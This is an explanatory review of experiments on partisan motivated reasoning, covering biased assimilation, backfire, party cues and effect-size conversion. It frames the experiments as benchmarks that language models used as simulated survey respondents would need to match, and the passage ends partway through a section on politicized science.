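# Directional motivated reasoning in politics: the experiments and effect sizes a language model survey respondent would have to reproduce

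## What directional motivated reasoning is and how language models are used as survey respondents

Directional motivated reasoning is processing information so as to reach a conclusion one already wants. In politics it typically means applying a double standard to evidence. Suppose a Republican who supports the death penalty and a Democrat who opposes it both read a report on whether executions deter murder. The researchers compared ten pairs of neighbouring American states, one with the death penalty and one without. In eight pairs, the state with the death penalty had the higher murder rate. The Democrat thinks this is a sensible comparison. The Republican objects that ten pairs are very few, that the researchers chose them, and that neighbouring states differ in much besides their laws. These objections are reasonable, but if the result had been reversed, the Republican probably would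 not have thought of them and the Democrat probably would have.

Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on this tendency since the 1970s. Some researchers have recently begun to give survey questions to language models instead of people. To replace human answers in political research, the models' answers must show the same double standard, at about the same strength and under the same conditions.

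### Accuracy goals and directional goals

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals, and most later work relies on this distinction. She defined a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. A person with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion. Kunda argued that both kinds of goal influence which beliefs people recall and which rules of inference they apply. People with an accuracy goal use the beliefs and rules that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use those most likely to yield the conclusion they want.

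Experimenters usually create an accuracy goal by giving participants more reason to avoid mistakes. In studies by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, participants who expected to justify their views to others gave less undue weight to the evidence presented first in a simulated murder trial. Those who learned only after seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their views judged much as they would have otherwise, which suggests that expecting to do so changed how people processed the evidence and not merely how careful they wished to appear. But an accuracy goal does not always help. In another of these experiments, irrelevant information swayed people who expected to justify a prediction more than it swayed other participants, apparently because they thought harder about all the information.

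Kunda argued that people with directional goals try to assemble a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they draw the conclusion they want only when they can find support for it. This limit is the most important part of the theory for anyone who wants to simulate directional reasoning. Bias enters through the search for support. For example, a student who hopes to do well at university recalls past successes more readily than past failures, and may construct a small theory of why people with that temperament succeed. The student believes the conclusion is reasoned and does not notice that the same memory also contains evidence for the opposite conclusion.

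A 1989 experiment by Sherman and Kunda illustrates the limit. Participants read a detailed description of a study which found either that caffeine sped up the progress of a serious disease or that it slowed it. Those with a reason to disbelieve the result (heavy consumers who read that caffeine was harmful, light consumers who read that it was protective) rated the methods as less sound. They still distinguished the method's stronger features from its weaker ones, but gave the strong features less credit than other readers did. Directional motivated reasoning should therefore lead people to give less weight to uncongenial information, meaning information that challenges their views or party. A simulated respondent that rejected all such information would resemble people no better than one that treated both sides alike.

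The theory has had a rival from the start. Critics in the 1970s argued that people may reach apparently self-serving conclusions simply by reasoning from what they already believe, without any motive. The Republican may have honest grounds for thinking that executions deter, and so for suspecting a study that finds otherwise. Kunda granted that most experiments on how people evaluate research do not rule this out. Her best counter-example was an earlier study of her own, in which people read an article on the health risks of caffeine for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who had nothing at stake, consumption made no such difference. The men presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine as the women, and the argument is good only if they did.

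Later authors have mostly kept the two goals but disagreed about how they relate. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat them as separate quantities, so a person may badly want both the truth and a certain answer at the same time. Others place them at opposite ends of one scale, where more of one means less of the other. "Motivated reasoning" without an adjective now generally refers to cases where the directional goal is stronger.

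### Four outcomes

Researchers have looked for the effects of directional goals in four kinds of answer, and people discussing them often switch between them without saying so. The death penalty report can illustrate all four.

A rating of evidence is a judgement of how well the researchers did their work, or how convincing the result is. An interpretation of data is a conclusion about what the numbers show, such as whether the table of twenty states is evidence for or against deterrence. That question has a correct answer, which a question about quality usually lacks. An opinion on a policy, such as a bill to abolish the death penalty, is a statement of support or opposition, commonly on a seven-point scale. A change of belief is the difference between what a person thought before and after reading, in this example about whether executions deter.

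The same reader can seem biased on some of the four measures and not on others. The Republican might rate the report as poor, read its table correctly, become slightly less sure that executions deter, and still support the death penalty because murderers deserve it. An experimenter who recorded only the rating would find bias, while one who recorded only the change in belief would find a response to evidence.

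Opinions and beliefs are also hard to interpret because partisans can disagree after reading a report even if they use it in the same way. Suppose the Republican begins 80 per cent confident that executions deter murder and the Democrat 20 per cent, and both regard the report's result as twice as likely if executions do not deter. Under Bayes' rule, each should halve the odds that executions deter. The Republican's odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or 67 per cent, and the Democrat's fall from 1:4 to 1:8, or 11 per cent. They still disagree by 56 points, so a survey that asked for their views only after the reading would show a wide partisan gap that was not caused by how they read the report.

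For this reason, *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 51 experiments, excluded any study whose only measure was a general political attitude. It kept ratings of a study's quality, judgements of a politician's behaviour, and support for a specific policy described in the materials. It also required a matched-information design, in which the material is identical except for whether it favours the participant's side. A judgement should not change when only something irrelevant to it changes, so if participants rate the same method higher when they like its result, the result must be influencing the rating. Ditto and colleagues add that matching makes prior belief a less plausible explanation but does not rule it out.

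### Reading r and d

A matched-information design produces an average for congenial material and another for uncongenial material. The difference between them is the partisan bias effect. Experiments may use different scales, such as a seven-point scale or a scale from 0 to 10, so researchers convert the difference into a standard unit. Two such units are in common use.

The simpler measure is d, the standardized difference, which is the raw difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (see the textbook chapter *Effect Sizes*). The standard deviation is roughly how far individual ratings typically are from their average. If people rate a congenial study 4.75 out of 7 on average and an uncongenial one 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.75 divided by 1.5, or 0.5.

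The other unit is r, the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities go together. Here the first quantity is 1 if the participant saw the congenial version and 0 if the participant saw the uncongenial one, and the second is the participant's rating. An r of 0 means that the two versions received the same average rating. An r of 1 would require every congenial rating to be the same number and every uncongenial rating to be the same lower number, which never happens with people.

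The software guide *Converting Between r, d, and Odds Ratios* gives the approximation r = d/√(d² + 4). Solving it for d yields

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

The 4 in the guide's formula applies to two groups of equal size. In general, the term is 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of participants in one group.

Ditto and colleagues found an average effect of r = 0.245. Dividing twice r (0.49) by the square root of 1 − r² (0.970) gives a d of about 0.51, which is almost exactly the size of the difference of three-quarters of a point in the example above. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of the ratings of congenial material then lie above the average rating of uncongenial material, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The conversion is rough because the formula assumes two separate groups, and in some of the 51 experiments each participant saw both versions. It is a common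 mistake to compare an r from one paper directly with a d from another, which makes one of two equal effects look about twice as large as the other, because d is about twice r in this range.

### Language models as respondents

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text and writes by drawing from among them. To survey a model, a researcher puts the questionnaire in the prompt, the text the model receives, and asks for a number in reply. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four human experiments on ten models in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. They gave each model the information and questions from the original studies and asked it to reply with each question's number followed by a numeric response. Because the drawing of words is partly random, the same prompt can produce different answers, so the researcher sends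 it many times and treats each reply as one participant. A model used this way is called a simulated respondent.

Forty replies to one prompt, however, differ only through random sampling, whereas forty people differ in what they know, what they value and how closely they read. This affects the calculation above because d divides the difference between average ratings by the standard deviation of the ratings. If a model's ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.2, a raw difference of 0.2 on a seven-point scale gives a d of 1, twice the human figure, though hardly anyone would notice such a difference in a person. A comparison between models and people needs the raw averages as well as the standardized effect.

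Researchers can restore some variety by adding a persona to the prompt. A persona is a description of a person for the model to answer as, such as a 58-year-old Republican from Ohio who attends church weekly. By changing the persona from one prompt to the next, researchers can build a simulated sample with the same mix of ages and parties as a real one.

Such samples appeal to researchers mainly because they are cheap and quick to collect. The four experiments that Pate and colleagues repeated had 8,558 human participants, whereas a program can give a model a questionnaire thousands of times without recruiting anybody. A researcher could try out several wordings before paying for a real survey, or estimate how the public would respond to an argument that no one has made yet. For these uses, a model must get average opinion right, and its answers must also shift as people's do when the wording,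 the source or the result changes.

In machine learning, "base model" ordinarily means a model that developers have trained to continue text but not yet to hold a conversation, follow instructions or decline requests. Pate and colleagues use "base" to mean a model that answers without a persona. Their ten models include GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all of which have had chat training. Below, a base language model is one that answers without a persona, and a pretrained-only model is one without chat or safety training. The distinction matters because chat training may itself teach a model to treat political arguments even-handedly or to withhold an opinion, so results from chat-trained models don't establish what a pretrained-only model would do.

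Unlike a human partisan, a base language model has no party, so it has no side to favor. Hutmacher and colleagues think relevance to a person's identity is probably the key to predicting how much motivated reasoning will occur, though they allow that it may also occur without such relevance. A human Democrat who is told that congressional Democrats back a bill has a reason to like it more, and a Republican has a reason to like it less, but neither prediction follows for a model with no stated identity.

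Measuring partisan bias requires both liberals and conservatives. Pate and colleagues compare models with Democratic participants wherever the original study reported results by party, on the ground that most models lean left, but this supplies only one of the two groups. Suppose everyone finds the liberal-friendly version of a study half a point more plausible, and partisans on each side add a full point to whichever version suits them. Liberals will then favour their version by 1.5 points and conservatives theirs by 0.5, and the average of the two gives the true bias of one point. A researcher with only the liberals' ratings could not tell how much of the 1.5 points was bias and how much was a real difference between the versions. Ditto and colleagues excluded studies with participants from only one ideological group, and testing a left-leaning model without a persona amounts to such a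 study.

Researchers can test some manipulations on a model that has no party. An instruction to weigh the arguments evenly, or a warning that others have politicized the science, can raise or lower support for a technology among respondents of any party, so researchers can check whether the model's support shifts in the same way. To test the effect of party endorsements or politically congenial results, they must either infer the model's side from its general lean or assign it one with a persona prompt. An experiment that uses a persona measures how the model portrays a partisan.

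## The 1979 capital punishment experiment and its successors

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) invented the study of ten pairs of neighbouring states for an experiment they published as *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. The title names their two findings. Biased assimilation means rating the same evidence as stronger when its result supports one's existing view. Attitude polarization means that opposed groups move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Later experimenters have repeatedly found biased assimilation but seldom attitude polarization. When they compare people who read different evidence, both sides have usually moved in the direction the evidence pointed.

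### Two invented studies

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class, asking whether they supported the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the research agreed with them. They then invited 48 students with strong and consistent views to take part, 24 supporters and 24 opponents, so the results apply only to people with committed views. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, describe the rest of the procedure, which they later repeated.

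Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding the opposite. One study compared neighbouring states, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty. The researchers varied which study came first and which method went with which result. If one method was better, the study using it would therefore support students' existing views about as often as it contradicted them.

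Each student first read a card giving only a study's result, then reported on a scale from −8 to 8 how much it had changed their support for the death penalty and their belief in deterrence. A second card described the study's method and what critics had said about it. The student rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short explanation, and again reported how much their views had changed. The student then repeated these steps with the opposing study.

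| Average rating, from −8 to 8 | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding the opposite | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding the opposite | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Supporters rated the quality of the study that favored their view 3.1 points higher than that of the other study on a 17-point scale, and opponents rated theirs 1.8 points higher. The average of the two differences, which cancels any general advantage of one version, is about 2.5 points. Opponents rated even the study that favored their view slightly below the midpoint, and their bias consisted of rating the other one much lower.

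The students also said that they had moved apart. By the end, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points less favourable. But when they had seen only the results, both groups reported moving in the direction of the evidence. Supporters said that the finding of deterrence had moved them 1.3 points towards the death penalty and that the contrary finding had moved them 0.7 points away from it. Opponents reported moving 0.4 points towards it and 0.9 points away. After reading the details and the criticisms, both groups reported moving towards their own side whatever the study had found. This would fit Kunda's view that people need material for a justification, since the second card contained objections they could use as they liked. This is weak evidence, though, because the pattern was much less clear when Guess and Coppock repeated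 the experiment.

### Reported change and measured change

To report how far a study has changed their minds, respondents have to remember their earlier view and compare it with their current one. A committed supporter who has just written an essay criticising a study may skip the comparison and report how strongly they feel. An answer of 1.5 would then reflect their attitude rather than a change in it. In a before-and-after measure, the researcher asks the same question twice and calculates the difference.

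Whether a study finds polarization depends a good deal on how it measures opinion change. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies of essays on controversial issues and found substantial biased assimilation, along with polarization in the changes people reported in their own views on capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication of the 1979 experiment that measured opinion before and after has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded instead that polarization after mixed evidence is real but infrequent. They distinguished people who move from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who start out neutral and form a view.

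A before-and-after measure that uses a single seven-point question could miss some polarization. The people most likely to polarize are near the ends of the scale, and someone who already answers 7 cannot move any higher.

A more serious flaw in the 1979 design, which better questions would not have fixed, is that it had no control group. All 48 students read the same mixed evidence, so there is no way to know what they would have said after reading something else, or nothing. Perhaps writing essays about the death penalty is enough to harden people's views. To measure the effect of the evidence, a researcher has to randomly assign different evidence to different people.

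### Ratings, reading time and the choice of what to read

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) suspected that psychologists had failed to detect polarization because their materials were too mild and their attitude scales too crude. They took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from real campaigners, including the National Rifle Association and the civil rights organisation NAACP, and edited them to be equally complex. They measured attitudes with six questions instead of one. Their participants were Stony Brook University students, 126 in the first experiment and 136 in a nearly identical second. They also gave all participants an accuracy goal, asking them to be even-handed and telling them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

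In one task, each participant rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. Taber and Lodge put both attitudes and the balance of each person's ratings on scales from 0 to 1, then estimated how steeply the balance rose with attitude. A slope of zero would mean no bias. The slopes ran from 0.33 to 0.47 across the two issues and two experiments. Among the third of participants who scored highest on a 17-question political knowledge quiz, they ran from 0.48 to 0.67. Among the lowest-scoring third, only one of the four slopes was distinguishable from zero.

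A computer recorded how long people spent on each argument. On average they took only a second or two longer over uncongenial ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with more knowledge or stronger attitudes took four to seven seconds longer, an increase of 25 to 50 per cent. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked participants to list their thoughts about some of the arguments. Uncongenial arguments prompted more thoughts, nearly all of them hostile. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had already found that people scrutinise incompatible arguments longer and judge them weaker. Taber and Lodge add that doing this well takes knowledge, because a person who knows little about gun control has few objections to raise.

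In the other task, participants chose what to read. They saw a grid of sixteen hidden arguments, labelled only by source, and opened eight. The most knowledgeable participants chose sources on their own side 70 to 75 per cent of the time. The most knowledgeable opponents of stricter gun control, for instance, typically opened six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from the other side. A survey that gives every respondent, human or simulated, the same text cannot detect this kind of bias.

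Taber and Lodge did find polarization using a before-and-after measure. In the most knowledgeable third, people who rated the affirmative action arguments became about 27 per cent more extreme. By the estimated equation, someone who began at 0.8 on the attitude scale would finish at 0.87, and someone who began at 0.2 would finish at 0.11. Participants whose ratings were most biased also polarized, while the most even-handed did not. This is the best evidence for the polarization reported in 1979, but it isn't strong. The subgroups contained only about 40 people each, several of the estimates were significant only by a lenient test, and every participant saw arguments from both sides, so again there was no control group.

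These results may be compatible with the failures to find polarization. *Measuring processing biases in balanced argument experiments* presents a mathematical model in which hearing both sides moderates opinions, while filtering the arguments in favour of one's existing view polarizes them. In the model, opinions moderate when the filtering is weak and switch sharply to polarizing once it is strong enough. Perhaps some of Taber and Lodge's best-informed students were past that point and most people are not.

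The biased ratings are much easier to reproduce. In *Political ideology, mood response, and the confirmation bias*, Dickinson (2022) repeated the gun control task with a preregistered plan, meaning one published before the data were collected. The sample of 611 American adults, about half conservative and half liberal, was more balanced than a class of students. They rated three arguments for gun rights and three against, and their ratings showed the same bias.

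### Movement towards the evidence

Guess and Coppock gave the death penalty materials, with new dates and graphs, to adults they recruited online. One group of 118 read one study on each side, as the Stanford students had. When the researchers analysed this group using the 1979 method, they reproduced the 1979 results. Supporters rated the study that favoured their view 3.2 points higher for quality than the opposing study, and opponents rated the study that favoured their own view 2.8 points higher. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points towards the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 3.1 points away from it.

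But this was only one of six groups. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned other participants to read two studies finding deterrence, two finding the opposite, or pairs that included an inconclusive study. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects the paper without changing its conclusions, gives the total number of participants as 686. Everyone answered the same seven-point questions before and after reading the studies. Guess and Coppock estimated that, among both supporters and opponents of capital punishment, belief in deterrence was about one point higher in people who read two studies finding deterrence than in people who read two finding the opposite.

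Support for the death penalty moved less. On the same comparison, the difference was 0.68 points for supporters and 0.23 for opponents, and the estimates for opponents were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This would be expected if many people oppose executions for reasons unrelated to deterrence. Among supporters, nearly all the movement came from the uncongenial studies. Each lowered support by about a third of a point, while congenial studies added almost nothing. Supporters began near the top of the scale and had little room to rise, but a theory in which people only keep or strengthen their existing views would not predict the drop in their support.

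Two further experiments covered the minimum wage and gun control. In the first, 1,169 people watched pairs of videos about the minimum wage. Compared with one video on each side, two videos in favour of an increase raised existing supporters' preferred minimum wage by $1.40 an hour and opponents' by $0.60. Two videos against an increase lowered these figures by $1.70 and $0.70. The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people in the days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Most of its effects were close to zero. In the clearest one, evidence linking stricter gun laws to more gun deaths and injuries reduced support among the laws' existing supporters by about seven percentage points.

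Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that these are averages, which could hide a few people who moved against the information. If many people had done so, opinions should have become more spread out. The spread did not grow in the gun control experiment, and there was no reliable sign that it grew in the death penalty experiment. It was wider after one of the mixed pairs of minimum wage videos than after neutral videos, but this could also happen if everyone moved with the information and some moved further than others. Guess and Coppock also allow that people might react differently in a heated argument than to a calm summary of research.

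Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, measured both argument ratings and opinions, and varied whether the evidence was mixed. Their 124 students gave opinions on six issues, including abortion, animal testing and school uniforms. Each student then read six arguments in favour on one issue, six against on another, three of each on a third, and none on the rest. The students gave higher ratings to arguments that matched their opinions, and this bias was about the same whether the arguments were one-sided or mixed. Their opinions still became more favourable after arguments in favour and less favourable after arguments against, and hardly changed after a mixture.

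Bardolph and Coulson found no sign that the direction of this movement depended on students' prior opinions. Students with strong convictions mostly kept their opinions, and those with weaker convictions moved slightly towards the middle. The higher students rated the arguments, the further their opinions moved towards them, whether or not they had agreed to begin with. So a biased rating, whether it comes from a motive or from prior belief, probably makes an unwelcome argument less persuasive, but it does not turn the argument into support for the other side.

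*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) argues more generally that people with very different starting opinions respond to persuasive information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount. EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on politics, counts 23 randomized experiments in the book. In one of them, participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. Democrats began more than a point below Republicans on a seven-point scale, but both groups moved between half a point and a full point towards the tax, which is a large effect for this kind of research. Coppock's 2019 draft of the book gives a typical effect as about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and estimates that a third to a half of it remains after ten days.

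When the parties move in parallel like this, the distance between them does not change. People can also be quite hostile to a message and still be moved by it. In Coppock's example, a progressive whose uncle argues for border security over Thanksgiving dinner may come away furious with the uncle but slightly more willing to spend money on the border. However, Coppock excludes most effects of group cues from the thesis, so it does not cover what happens when people learn which side supports a policy.

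### Corrections that backfire

Backfire, or backlash, occurs when people who read only information that contradicts their view become more convinced of it. This is a stronger claim than polarization after mixed evidence, where people also read information that supports their view. The best-known case comes from a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read a correction stating that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them.

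Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested how common backfire is. In five experiments with more than 10,100 participants, they corrected misleading statements by politicians of both parties on 52 issues. An earlier round had covered 36 topics and 8,100 people, and Poynter (2016) reported that they detected backfire only on the Iraq claim. Across all five experiments, they concluded that no correction was capable of producing it. According to their results as quoted by the psychology blog *Mind Hacks*, corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85 per cent of issues among liberals, 96 per cent among moderates and 83 per cent among conservatives. The effect of corrections depended somewhat on whether the politician shared the participant's ideology, but not enough to reverse it.

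There are a few exceptions. Guess and Coppock cite a 2014 experiment in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of them less willing to vaccinate. Nyhan and Reifler found this again in 2015 with the flu vaccine. Guess and Coppock also cite work in which some messages about climate change had the opposite of the intended effect on Republicans. Backfire seems possible, but a researcher who picked an issue and a correction at random should not expect to see it.

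Simulated supporters and opponents of capital punishment would each have to rate the study that supported their view as better done and more convincing, by a margin similar to that of the human participants. Both groups would also have to move modestly towards whatever evidence they read, as measured both by before-and-after questions and by comparison with simulated respondents who read something else.

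## Party endorsements and partisan polarization

In politics, people often hear who supports a bill before they hear what is in it, but participants in the death penalty experiments did not learn which party agreed with the research they read. A party cue is a statement that a party or its leaders support or oppose a policy. To measure its effect, researchers describe the same policy to everyone and change only the party named as its supporter. If Democratic participants like the policy more when Democrats endorse it than when Republicans do, the endorsement must have caused the difference.

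### One welfare policy with different supporters

The best-known experiment of this kind is Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003). Cohen told students they were taking part in a memory study and gave them an invented newspaper report on a state welfare proposal. The generous version offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition, with benefits lasting up to eight years. The stringent version offered $250 a month and partial medical insurance for a year and a half. Real American programmes fell between the two.

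Half the students read a report that 95 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the proposal. The other half read a report with the percentages swapped. Each report also quoted a politician from each party. The participants were 48 liberals and 31 conservatives, all with strong partisan views and strong feelings about welfare. Cohen excluded seven of them from the analysis, mostly because they misremembered the report.

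| Average support, from 1 to 7 | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Generous policy, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent policy, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous policy, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent policy, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals supported whichever policy Democrats endorsed, and conservatives supported whichever policy Republicans endorsed. On average, switching the endorsement changed support by 2.3 points among liberals and 2.8 among conservatives. Support was highest among conservatives who read that Republicans wanted to give poor families $800 a month and send them to college.

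Republican support helped the generous policy more than the stringent one, and Democratic support showed a weaker tendency to help the stringent policy more. Cohen had not expected this pattern. The students had evidently noticed what the policies contained. One explanation Cohen offers is that people trust a source more when it speaks against its usual bias. A conservative might reasonably suppose that Republicans would back such an expensive programme only if it worked unusually well.

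Ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1, so the effect size (d) is above 2 for both liberals and conservatives, more than four times the average of 0.51 in the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues. The design favoured a large effect, because the students were committed partisans, the endorsements were nearly unanimous, and the experiment compared support from one party with support from the other. Comparing an endorsement with no endorsement usually gives a smaller difference.

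Two further experiments made that comparison. In one, 54 liberal students each read one welfare policy. Those who saw no endorsement rated the generous policy 4.75 on average and the stringent one 3.31. Democratic support raised the average rating of the stringent policy to 5.00, while Republican support lowered that of the generous policy to 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as those who said they knew little.

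A conservative who reads that Republicans favour $800 a month might assume that Democrats want even more, and support the Republican plan as the cheaper option. To prevent that assumption, Cohen's other experiment showed 31 conservatives both policies side by side. Without endorsements, they preferred the stringent policy, by 4.71 to 3.00. When Republicans backed the generous policy and Democrats the stringent one, they preferred the generous policy, by 5.00 to 3.57. Across the two experiments, endorsements changed support by between 1.1 and 2 points compared with no endorsements.

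Cohen found little sign that students who saw an endorsement stopped reading about the policy. Conservatives who saw endorsements said they had read as closely as those who saw none, and they remembered about as many details of the policies (9.8 on average, against 10.1). Cohen argues that an endorsement changes what people take a policy to be. On this account, a Republican thinks of a job training programme as teaching skills after learning that other Republicans support it, but as giving money away after learning that they oppose it. The thoughts these conservatives wrote down did not fit this explanation, since they were no more favourable to a policy when Republicans backed it. But in a fourth study, endorsements did change the facts people assumed about a policy and the moral values they connected with it.

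The students denied that their party had influenced them. Those in the original experiment rated how much different factors had contributed to their opinion, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 5.7 to the details of the proposal, 5.9 to their own philosophy of government and only 3.3 to what typical Democrats or Republicans believed. Cohen suspected that some might be embarrassed to admit the influence, so he had 29 more liberals answer anonymously and seal their questionnaires in envelopes. Those who had read that Democrats opposed the generous policy supported it less than those who had seen no endorsement, but did not rate the influence of the parties significantly higher.

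Cohen concluded that people are unaware of their group's influence, but the evidence that they are completely unaware is weaker than the evidence for the influence itself. Participants who had read where the parties stood rated the parties' influence about half a point higher than those who had not, both among the 54 liberals who each read a single policy and among the 29 who answered anonymously. In groups this small, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

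### What people do when they know more about the policy

Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, reported two experiments in which participants who had information about a policy responded to it at least as much as they did to cues from party leaders. The cues did not seem to stop them thinking about the policy. Bullock therefore disputed the idea that people ignore a policy's content once they know where their party stands, but cautioned that people outside experiments seldom have even modest information about policies.

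Cohen's students also had a description of the policy, so information alone cannot explain the different results. The small number of students and their unusually strong views probably matter. A 2009 experiment by the political scientist Adam Berinsky, with 4,019 American adults, produced a less extreme result on a question about military intervention in South Korea. Changing the parties' positions from both opposing intervention to both supporting it raised respondents' support by 12 to 22 per cent. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties moved support by 5 to 12 per cent.

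The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a more recent study by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, which also suggests that information weakens party cues. People who received clear information about a policy were less likely to base their opinions on those cues. However, encouraging people to think harder about politics did not measurably reduce their party's influence. This is some evidence against the view that people follow their party mainly because they aren't trying, and it leaves open what kind of encouragement would work.

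### Asking people to justify their party or their opinion

If people follow party cues because they want to agree with their party, reminding them of their party loyalty should strengthen the cues' effect, and giving them a reason to be accurate should weaken it. Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook tested both predictions in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (2014). Participants read a summary of the US Energy Independence Act of 2007 and rated their support for it from 1 to 7.

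The experiment combined five kinds of endorsement with three kinds of motivation, for a total of 15 conditions. The summary mentioned no endorsement, an endorsement by Democrats or by Republicans, agreement between the two parties, or support from some members of each party. To create a directional goal, the researchers told some participants that they would later have to justify their party affiliation. To create an accuracy goal, they told others that they would have to justify their opinion of the law. The rest received neither prompt, and those among them who also saw no endorsement were the control group.

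The control group excludes participants who read a party endorsement, even if they received no prompt. A participant who reads that Democrats support the law may be influenced by that endorsement without any reminder of party loyalty. If such participants formed the baseline, the experiment would measure only what the reminder added and would miss the effect of the endorsement itself.

Participants given a directional prompt moved towards their party's position, compared with the control group. Those given an accuracy prompt expressed about the same opinions as the control group, as Pate and colleagues also note. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook found that support from some members of each party reduced partisan motivated reasoning too, but agreement between the parties did not. This makes sense if people are looking for a position to adopt. A Democrat who hears that both parties back a law still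 knows what Democrats think, but has no clear position to follow after hearing that each party is divided.

The accuracy result is informative only alongside the other results, because a respondent who ignored party endorsements would also answer like the control group after an accuracy prompt. The same endorsements shifted the opinions of people who did not receive the prompt, which shows that the prompt had an effect.

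The prompts may also have changed more than people's goals. Having to justify a party affiliation brings the party to mind and may suggest that the researchers expect a loyal answer, while having to justify an opinion of a law directs attention to the law. This could help explain why the second prompt worked but general encouragement to think harder, in the study by McKay and a colleague, did not, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

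### Polarized parties and strong arguments

In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus asked whether people rely more on their party when the parties are far apart. They used two policies, oil drilling, which Republicans tended to support, and the DREAM Act, which Democrats tended to support. The act would have let some immigrants who arrived as children gain legal status.

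For each policy, participants read one argument in favour and one against. Each argument could be strong or weak, which gave four combinations. The researchers presented each combination in three ways: with no party endorsements, with endorsements and a statement that the parties were not far apart, or with endorsements and a statement that they were far apart. These 12 conditions, plus a control group that read no arguments or endorsements, made 13 conditions per policy and 26 across the two policies.

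In the most revealing conditions, a participant's own party had the weaker argument. Participants tended to side with the stronger argument against their party when the parties were not far apart. When the parties were polarized, they tended to side with their party, and the strength of the arguments mattered much less. They were also more confident in the opinions they formed this way. Pate and colleagues note that participants' ratings of the arguments also moved in their party's direction when the parties were polarized.

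The parties took the same sides in both sets of conditions, so changing only the description of their division was enough to change how people used the arguments. This is the best evidence among these four studies that polarization affects the reasoning itself, but individual comparisons are not very precise. The smallest condition had only 44 participants, and the analysis then has to split them by party. An average across several conditions is more trustworthy than any single condition's result.

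Kevin Mullinix added personal stakes to the design in *Partisanship and Preference Formation* (2016). Participants considered tax cuts or a proposed education law called the Student Success Act. Mullinix varied whether the parties were polarized and whether the proposal would affect the participant directly. The study had 20 conditions, including two controls. Participants rated their support from 0 to 10 and the strength of arguments from 1 to 7.

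Party endorsements, polarization and the importance of the issue all affected both kinds of answer. Personal importance is harder to interpret than polarization. Pate and colleagues treat it as a source of directional goals, and a person who would gain from a tax cut does have a reason to want it to be a good idea. But that person also has a reason to find out what the proposal would do, and may be less willing to leave the decision to a party. A simulation should therefore reproduce the pattern across Mullinix's conditions, not just show more bias whenever an issue is important.

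### Politicized science without a party cue

In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (2015), Bolsen and Druckman studied a different trigger. They asked about fracking, which releases oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock, and carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon used in energy technology. According to slides from a Society for Risk Analysis webinar (SRA 2018), they randomly assigned 2,484 participants to one of six conditions for each technology.

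Bolsen and Druckman gave some participants scientific information about a technology, and gave others that information plus a message that politicized the science. They tested ways of countering the message, including a warning before it, a correction after it, and a prompt to form an accurate opinion. They measured support on a seven-point scale, and the main result was the share of people who answered 5 or higher.

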